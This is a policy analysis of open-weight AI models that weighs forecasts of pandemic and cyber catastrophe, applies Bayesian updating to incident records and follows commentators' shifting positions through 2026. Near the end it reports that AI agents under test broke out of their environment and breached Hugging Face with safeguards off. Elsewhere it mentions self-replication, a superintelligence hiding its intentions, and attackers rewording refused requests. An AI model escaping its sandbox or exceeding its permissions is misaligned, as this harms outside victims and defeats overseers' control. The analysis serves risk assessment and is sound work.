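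None of these forecasts isolates the effect of open weights. The closest comes from the Forecasting Research Institute survey, where respondents put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate dropped to 0.4% if governments required the leading models to be closed, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and companies that sell DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Keeping models closed could account for most of that 0.85-point drop or very little of it, since screening alone might have caused nearly all of it.

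Broader surveys give very different estimates because they use different definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For the worst of these, dangerous capabilities, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a May and June 2026 survey, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

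The second survey counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. MIT counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also reported the mean answer, which a few very worried respondents can raise a lot. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, its experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 and put a quarter of that chance before 2031, which implies about 16% by then, close to MIT's figure. They most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from someone using AI as a weapon.

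The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a crowd estimate, from late 2025, of a 7% chance that bioengineering causes a major outbreak before 2030. That is about 1.7% a year, several times the experts' figure for epidemics, but the two are not directly comparable because the crowd's estimate includes diseases of animals and crops.

### How much risk would cancel the benefits?

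The forecasts are easier to use alongside a break-even point, the yearly chance of catastrophe at which open-weight models do as much harm as good. It equals the yearly benefits minus the yearly limited harms, divided by the harm a catastrophe would do.

In an example with invented figures, open-weight models bring $25 billion a year in benefits and do $5 billion a year in limited harm, such as fraud and break-ins, so without a catastrophe they are worth $20 billion a year. A catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, which is 30 million deaths at $1 million each. The models would break even if the chance of a catastrophe were $20 billion divided by $30 trillion, which is 0.067% a year, or one in 1,500.

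If the limited harms double to $10 billion, the break-even chance falls only to 0.05%. Given these benefits, then, whether hackers did $5 billion or $10 billion of damage would change few verdicts. The value placed on a life matters far more. At $10 million per death, the top of Greenblatt's range, the catastrophe costs $300 trillion and the break-even chance is 0.0067%. The size of the outbreak matters as much. If it killed 2.5 million people, the figure Righetti uses for a typical epidemic of this kind, the catastrophe would cost $2.5 trillion at $1 million per death, and the break-even chance would rise to 0.8%.

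Nearly all the serious forecasts lie between 0.0067% and 0.8%, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. At Greenblatt's 0.1%, with the original figures, the expected loss from catastrophe is $30 billion a year and open weights do $10 billion of net harm. Parry and colleagues' 0.2% covers every human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents. If open weights were responsible for a third of it, and every such outbreak were as bad as Covid, the models' benefits and expected harms would be almost exactly equal.

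If the benefits of open weights are small, limited harms alone could outweigh them. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models actually saved customers at most $1.23 billion in 2025. Against that saving alone, $5 billion of limited harm would make open weights harmful on net even with no risk of a pandemic, but the saving leaves out privacy, research and other benefits nobody has priced. The $5 billion figure is at least as uncertain. Experts in the 2026 survey expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. If open weights accounted for a fifth of that difference, their share would be about $5 billion, but no one has measured the share, which could be a half or almost nothing. These losses also exclude the harm from sexual images of children and classmates.

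Dollar totals also treat one pandemic as equal to a very large number of small losses that add up to the same amount. Someone who thinks society should pay extra to avoid ruin, as people do when they insure their houses, would want the risk to be well below the break-even point before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### What an incident or a quiet month should change

An incident is evidence that open weights add risk only to the extent that it is more likely if they do than if they don't. A month without incidents is evidence against added risk only to the extent that open weights would make such a month less likely if they did add risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the revision in each case.

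Suppose, again with invented numbers, that major cyber incidents occur independently at an average rate of 0.1 a month if open release adds no risk and 0.3 a month if it does. Someone starts with a 50% belief that it adds risk. The chance of a month with no incidents is 90.5% without added risk and 74.1% with it. Such a month is likely in either case, so it should lower the belief only to 45% (74.1 divided by the sum of 74.1 and 90.5). The chance of exactly one incident is 9.0% without added risk and 22.2% with it, so a month with one incident should raise the belief from 50% to 71%.

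A year without an incident has a 30.1% chance if there is no added risk and a 2.7% chance if there is, so it lowers the belief that there is added risk to 8%. The table gives the results for different starting beliefs.

| What happens | Belief if it started at 10% | If it started at 50% | If it started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet month | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| One month with one incident | 21% | 71% | 96% |
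| A quiet year | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| A year with one incident | 3% | 21% | 71% |
| A year with three incidents | 21% | 71% | 96% |

A sceptic who initially puts the probability that release adds risk at 10% should still think it unlikely after an incident in the first month, and a critic who starts at 90% should still hold nearly even odds after a year without incidents. If a single incident occurs in a year, an undecided person's probability should fall to 21%, because three or four incidents would be normal if release added risk.

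### Why a quiet year reveals so little about a pandemic

The same method gives a very different result for rare catastrophes. Suppose one hypothesis is that open weights add nothing to the yearly chance of a pandemic, and the other is that they add 0.1 percentage points. A quiet year is almost equally likely under both, so it lowers an undecided person's belief in the second hypothesis only from 50% to 49.98%. Ten quiet years would lower it to 49.8%. It would take 2,400 quiet years to match the effect of one quiet year in the cyber example.

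So the absence of a pandemic since capable open models appeared is no argument against Greenblatt's estimate. A pandemic would also be weaker evidence for it than most people would assume, unless investigators found out how it began. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that open weights raise the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak from 0.2% to 0.3%. An outbreak of unknown origin should raise that 50% only to 60%. Evidence that the attacker had used a downloaded model, and could not have managed without it, would raise it far more.

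Tests are more informative in the meantime. The laboratory trial led forecasters to cut their median risk estimate by a third, which is more than a year without an incident could justify. Failed plots could also help, because they should be more common than successful ones. If there were 100 detectable failures for every pandemic, an added pandemic risk of 0.1% a year would produce one extra failure every ten years on average. Ten years without any would then lower a 50% belief in that added risk to 27%.

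Astral Codex Ten relies on a similar idea to argue that governments can wait. The author reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it 1,000 times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act. But the author concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there may be no attempt between those two points. If attempts happen once every five years on average and that period lasts one year, the chance of any warning is only 18%. The author thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance would be 86%, but nobody knows whether the rate will rise that much before attacks become far deadlier.

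### Where the updating calculation goes wrong

The cyber example assumes fixed rates, but each new model can change them. A quiet year with models like Kimi K3 is good evidence about K3 but weaker evidence about a successor with new capabilities. Suppose someone's belief has fallen to 8% after a quiet year, and then a stronger model comes out. They think there is a 30% chance that the new model makes the old record irrelevant, which would put them back at 50%. Their belief should then rise to about 21%, before any incident has happened.

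Closed models also improve, and if major incidents tripled because criminals were misusing Claude or GPT accounts, the calculation would wrongly count the increase against open weights. Comparing incidents involving open models with those involving closed ones would help, but investigators of the ARTEX attacks often couldn't establish which model the attackers had used or how they had accessed it.

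Incidents also come in clusters. If five break-ins in one month were independent, they would raise an undecided person's estimate to 99.5%. If all five came from one group, or from criminals copying a method that had just become public, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and 71% would be more reasonable. Terrorist attacks cluster too. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A long quiet period can precede such a wave, so it is less reassuring than the formula implies.

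Finally, many incidents never become public. For the poison ricin, Righetti found about eight publicly known cases in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Misuse of downloaded models is especially likely to be missing from the record. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic has made public five attempts to get Claude's help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous, all by people who concealed which country they were in. Anthropic could disclose these cases only because the requests passed through its service.

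Under-reporting weakens the evidence from quiet periods. If every ordinary cyber incident became public, but only a quarter of the extra ones caused by open weights did, the reported rate would be 0.15 a month with the added risk and 0.1 without it. A quiet year would then lower a 50% belief that open weights add risk to 35%, rather than to 8% as it would with full reporting.

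## How positions changed after the incidents of 2026

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, has left the clearest record of testing his own view against events. He took a position in April and strengthened it in early October. On 30 October he asked in print whether he had been wrong, following the flaws of Black October and CrowdStrike's description of Vapor Panda the day before.

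### Lambert in April and in October

Days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Lambert argued in Interconnects that people were turning several unknowns into one broad demand to restrict open models. He guessed that running a model of that size would take about 100 high-end chips and cost $10,000 a day, so it would help the best attackers but would not amount to "handing a nuke to every teenager". He called it a blessing that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 18 months. He also listed what he didn't know, including how much special expertise had gone into Mythos's hacking skills and how much of the world's software could be repaired in time. He conceded that cyber abuse might make it "morally grey" to publish text models above some level of ability.

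Two of those reasons weakened over the summer. Less than five months after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos at building exploits. The smaller Flash version built an exploit for about $20.

Lambert nonetheless went further on 6 October, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had visibly changed in the month or more since anyone could download it. He added that the leading critics of open weights had effectively made a "falsifiable prediction" that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure and do harm on a scale nobody had seen from AI,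 and he thought they would be wrong. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert also admitted in the post that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years.

By 30 October Lambert was "nervous" about this passage but largely stood by it. He still thought open models help balance attack and defence, and that an earlier open Mythos would not have upset the balance much. But he withdrew the word "fine". He now expected the whole industry to have to change how it maintains software, at great expense, and said he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had soberly described a new era of instability.

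Lambert revised his view of how painful the transition would be but hardly changed his view of open weights. That is defensible, because firms using closed models found the PHP flaws that caused the most alarm. In *Interconnects* (2026), he guesses that closed models find most of the new flaws, though he is very unsure of this. He also argues that most criminals run something like a business with a settled method, and that a gang living on phishing will not start writing exploits just because a serious flaw has appeared. This helps explain why damage has not yet risen in proportion to the number of flaws, but it is less reassuring about groups whose business is already exploitation.

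### Could the prediction have failed?

Lambert cited three examples of these warnings, all from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have access to unknown flaws in essentially all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable and says the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

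Anthropic was right that the ability would spread quickly. The other predictions are harder to judge. By December, hackers had used open-weight models against hundreds of organisations, and none of those attacks was a disaster in the sense Wiblin seems to have meant. But Wiblin and Mowshowitz were describing what would happen if attackers got Mythos in April. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected defenders, and that programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Even if defenders have repaired only some of them, a fairly calm autumn with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about how an unprepared world would have coped in the spring. Lambert's claim that things would have been fine can't be tested now either.

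None of the three quotations contains the prediction Lambert attributed to his opponents. Two are conditional on attackers having Mythos itself, and in the third Anthropic wrote only that the fallout could be severe. Lambert had heard this complaint and answered that what counts is how the public hears a warning. That may be a fair criticism of how people talked about Mythos, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the forecast came true.

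Even as Lambert worded it, the prediction has no date, no minimum amount of damage and no rule for deciding whether an open-weight model was responsible. The models Lambert called "current" were also soon out of date, since Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro within a month.

Each side can explain whatever happens. When the PHP flaws became public, 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline while its staff repaired older versions of PHP with Claude and used models on their own machines to simulate attacks. thezvi (2026) compared the episode to the Y2K bug, which could have gone badly without the work people did to prevent it. That comparison may well be right, but no series of incidents could refute someone who credits every quiet month to hard work or attributes every bad month to "acceleration".

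Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, made the vagueness more obvious. He wrote on 14 November that nobody had yet seen a "major hack" driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model, but that it was a matter of "when, not if". CrowdStrike had described Vapor Panda's campaign two weeks earlier. Lambert may not count that campaign as major because the group stole information and didn't shut anything down, though a foreign ministry whose mail was stolen might disagree. In October he had accepted that foreign adversaries were probably using such models to collect information secretly and on a large scale, but had treated that as different from mass harm.

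One testable prediction would be that, by 30 June 2027, investigators will have confirmed that an attack run mainly on an open-weight model stopped a hospital network, a power grid or a national payment system for at least a day. Critics and supporters could each put a probability on that now and see by July 2027 whose estimate was closer. The result still wouldn't show whether a closed model would have worked as well for the attackers.

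### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls himself neutral on open weights and would leave them alone for political reasons. He thinks societies hate preparing for threats but are eager to react to them, as they did with the September 11 attacks and Covid. He expects that anyone who demands restrictions in advance will lose a great deal of goodwill and probably fail, while the same restrictions will pass easily after the first serious harm. He therefore thinks people should campaign early only where it would be too late to learn from the first harm.

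This test leads him to support early action against a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal hacking qualifies, because he expects governments to panic and ban open weights after billions of dollars in damage and some lawsuits, long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he notes that among the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists, the median killed nobody, and he expects AI to make such attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic. He would be shocked if defenders with open models kept the harm small, but he thinks they deserve the chance to try.

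The most serious problem with this plan is that released models can't be recalled. A ban passed after a small disaster would stop the next model but leave the one that caused the disaster on thousands of hard drives. For hacking, this may be tolerable, because defenders keep patching and an old model can exploit fewer vulnerabilities each year. In biology, the same model would remain available to anyone who had followed the news and wanted to cause more harm. Waiting for a small disaster is safe only if the model that causes it can't also cause a large one.

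Progress also leaves less time than Alexander assumes. He relies on closed models being about six months ahead, so that their developers can see a danger coming and prepare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise treats open models' lag in hacking skills as time for people with the best closed systems to act, but AISI found that the lag was as little as four months and shrinking. If a government needs a year to pass a law and a new generation of open models arrives every four months, three generations will come out before the law passes.

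The first incident may itself be a large disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small warning incidents happen 0.9 times a year and large disasters 0.1 times a year, independently. A large disaster would come first 10% of the time. If a warning comes first and the government takes a year to impose restrictions, the chance of a large disaster during that year is 9.5%. The total chance of a large disaster before any restriction is about 19%.

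That figure overstates the harm from waiting, though, and Alexander has a good reply to it. He rejects the alternative, a campaign for a ban, which he thinks would fail. If the campaign had a 5% chance of success, and success removed the risk entirely, it would reduce the 19% by about one percentage point. Whether that reduction is worth the lost goodwill depends on how large the disaster would be and what else campaigners could have won. Someone who thinks the campaign has a 50% chance should reach a different conclusion.

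The events of autumn 2026 partly tested the mechanism. Attackers used open-weight models and the attacks made the news, but by early December the United States had not banned such models. Perhaps the damage was too small, or perhaps few people connected it with open weights. Joshua Saxe, who used to test models' hacking abilities at Meta, told ChinaTalk that no part of the American government tracks how adversaries use AI, and that he knew of none in any friendly government that does. He wants to found an organisation to do it and says that finding donors is easier than finding someone qualified to run it. Alexander's plan needs this kind of tracking, because an attack can serve as a warning only if people can tell who carried it out and what tools they used.

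Lambert makes almost the same political forecast as Alexander but dreads it. He wrote in *Interconnects* on 2 December 2026 that one cyberattack by a Chinese open-weight model could be enough to have all such models withdrawn, which he thinks would be bad policy. Alexander treats the same overreaction as the safety mechanism. If both are right about the politics, the strength of the restrictions will depend on how shocking the first big incident is, which may have little to do with how much danger open weights add.

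### What people say would change their minds

Ryan Greenblatt has given the most specific conditions. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he leaned towards release despite expecting many deaths, but he thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research. He suggested a threshold of algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, which would fit a year's improvement into eight months. His other main threshold is autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to new machines and get what it needs to keep running there without human help. He also thought the ability to speed up the development of new biological weapons would count against release, though he was less certain about this.

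He also named changes that would move him the other way. If researchers had basically solved the problem of AI systems pursuing their own goals, he might favour opening even very capable models. If closed developers gave outside safety researchers better access, the main benefit he sees in open weights would shrink.

None of Greenblatt's conditions requires an incident. A model could meet all of them in a laboratory before it had hurt anyone, and attackers could break into every bank in South Korea without any of them being met. People can therefore act before the harm, but outsiders may struggle to tell when a model has met the conditions, since the pace of research also depends on computing power and staff. Greenblatt adds that he might not campaign against release even after a model meets them, because he expects most companies and governments to stop publishing weights voluntarily by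 then.

Lambert's conditions are mostly about damage. He is watching how willing attackers are to cause physical harm in the United States or allied countries, and he distinguishes technology companies working harder from a situation where "public infrastructure is actually going down". He told a reader on Interconnects that he had never thought the very best models should be open, and that in some cases openness was riskier than before, which he said was "not something I love to say". He is less worried about replication than Greenblatt is, because large models run in relatively few data centres, where he thinks people would notice a copy.

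In the same exchange, Lambert revised a condition he had set. He had written that if an outside group deliberately used an open model to hack a company, he would expect severe restrictions on stronger open models. The reader answered that this was already happening. Lambert replied, "Impact matters," since failed hacking attempts were common long before AI. The change is sensible, but it replaced a condition anyone could check with one that depends on how much impact counts as enough.

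Anthropic's Dario Amodei would treat the results of the mandatory tests he proposes as the deciding evidence. Alexander already expects the harm, but would wait for the first clear case before putting effort into a ban.

### What developers changed

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders when it announced the model in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wrote that an open world needed "an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects' code for bugs with a GLM model if their maintainers wanted it. It also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. It released the weights about two weeks later.

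Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for about as long in the autumn. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert's co-host Florian Brand described this as a period of exclusive access, which more and more developers now take. During that period, anyone who wants the model has to buy it from its developer, so a short delay can be a safety measure, a way to make money, or both. Z.ai has a stronger case than Moonshot that its delay was a safety measure, because it warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

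In the autumn, Chinese developers made larger concessions than a delay. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, which is the only one of these concessions that users can't undo.

How much the other two matter depends on whether the companies kept the relevant material out of training or only trained the models to hold back what they know, which is much easier to undo. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effect but can't eliminate the risk. Removing it may also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, for example, needed a model that understood attack commands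 to investigate its own breach. Ding and Anderson report that the new models are better at defence, but attack and defence skills overlap a good deal.

Meta gave extra safety training to Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model it released in October, because people would run it without the filters that surround a hosted model. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. If he is right, the loss is small enough that other developers have little excuse to skip such training, though it is also the kind of protection that people remove most easily.

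### Beijing, Washington and two different worries

In July, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai that one participant in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took, on first reading, as a firm commitment to keeping AI open. But in October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

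The dates don't fit well with the idea that the October attacks caused the change. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentioned reports as early as 24 July, before Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, that Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset, which would give it a reason to keep the best models at home even if no criminal had ever used one.

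The American reactions are also hard to classify as responses to danger or to competition, because Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, only days after the breach at Hugging Face. It helps to ask whether a measure would still make sense if the model were harmless, and whether it would cover an equally dangerous American model.

The threats against Moonshot look like a response to competition. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*. The accusation would be just as serious if K3 were harmless, and it would not apply to a dangerous model from Meta. Pressure of this kind also predates the July breach. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that leading AI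 companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

The industry's open letter was a reaction to competition too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes it to the shock of K3 and the threat of restrictions that followed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who led the effort, made an openly commercial argument at the time, that free AI is good for chips and data centres. Amodei's call for compulsory tests is the clearest response to danger, since whether a model passed would depend on how dangerous it was, not on where it came from. He also pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would mostly restrict legitimate American businesses rather than the users people are worried about.

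China's draft contains both kinds of measure. The clause on attack tools is about danger, but the clause on world-leading models would apply even to a harmless model if it were capable enough.

American law had changed little by early December. ZeroHedge's *The Last Man Defending ‘Open’ AI Just Left The Building* (2026), a partisan article that favours open models, says the White House exempted open models entirely from a testing framework it issued on 4 August. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports from large developers and create an emergency power to shut systems down. An early analysis found that the bill would not end open-source AI, but called it awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. thezvi replied that no law can both guarantee that anyone may publish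 any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. That is logically correct, but a law could still reduce the risk in other ways, such as through the screening of DNA orders.

Uren predicted in July that the "golden age" of strong open-weight models was coming to an end. Since then, Alibaba has kept its flagship closed, but Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro, and Meta and Amazon have released the strongest American open models in a long time. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over a scandal about chips reaching China, Lambert called it a major setback for open models in the United States. If restrictions follow, the loss of a well-connected advocate may have contributed as much as any hacking incident.

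### What the polls asked

No national pollster seems to have asked Americans about open-weight models both before and after the incidents, so nobody can say whether the incidents changed public opinion on these models. The autumn polls were about AI in general.

Polls show that Americans want more control over AI. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, 47% wanted development to slow while people assess the safety of powerful systems, and 30% wanted it to pause. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% think AI is moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) bears more directly on open weights, reporting that more people worry about someone using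 AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own.

This is weak evidence of support for restricting open models. Someone who fears misuse might want the weights kept private, or might trust AI companies even less than criminals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. For a useful poll, pollsters would need to explain what an open-weight model is, ask separately about a ban on publishing weights and a ban on Chinese models, and repeat the questions after the next big incident.

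### Four questions for the next incident

Arguments about an incident usually start before anyone knows how the attacker worked. Four questions would show how much it says about open weights.

The first question is whether the attacker ran downloaded weights. If a company was hosting the model, it could have monitored the attacker's account and closed it, whatever the licence said. The second is whether a closed model with its normal safeguards would have refused the work. If it would have complied, withholding the weights would have changed little. The third is how much damage the attack did, counted in confirmed victims rather than targets. The fourth is whether defenders gained from the same model, since the harm from a release must be weighed against the attacks it helped stop.

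The table applies them to the breach at Hugging Face and to the attacks on South Korean banks.

| Question | Hugging Face, July | South Korean banks, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker run downloaded weights? | No. The agents ran on OpenAI's own closed models | Not confirmed. DeepSeek probably came through a proxy or reseller |
| Would a closed model have refused? | Closed models carried out the attack, with their public safeguards switched off | Unclear. The attacker also used the closed model Grok 4.6 |
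| How much damage did it do? | One company lost credentials and some internal data | Breaches affected about 25,000 people at one bank and 40,000 at another |
| Did defenders gain from the same model? | Not from the attacking models, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 helped the investigation | No known case |

The breach at Hugging Face is mainly evidence about how OpenAI tested its models. It is not evidence that open weights are dangerous, and it counts slightly in their favour. Saxe says the models had already broken out of their test environment twice without leaving OpenAI's systems, and that ordinary precautions, such as better isolation and people watching the runs, would have prevented the incident. A critic of open weights can still cite the breach as a preview of what a future open model might do without supervision, but that argument is about capability, and the July tests of hacking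 skill support it at least as well.

The Korean case is harder to judge. The campaign harmed ordinary customers, and the attackers used an open-weight model for most of the work. But if they did get access to DeepSeek through a reseller, better monitoring by hosting companies might have stopped the campaign, and the case is stronger evidence about that monitoring than about the decision to publish the model.

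Investigators could do most to answer the second question. CrowdStrike could take the requests from the attacker's exposed session histories, send them to several closed models with their safeguards on, and count the refusals. A high count wouldn't prove that the banks would have been safe, because a patient attacker rewords requests that fail. A count near zero would be more informative, because it would mean that keeping DeepSeek's weights private probably wouldn't have protected those customers.
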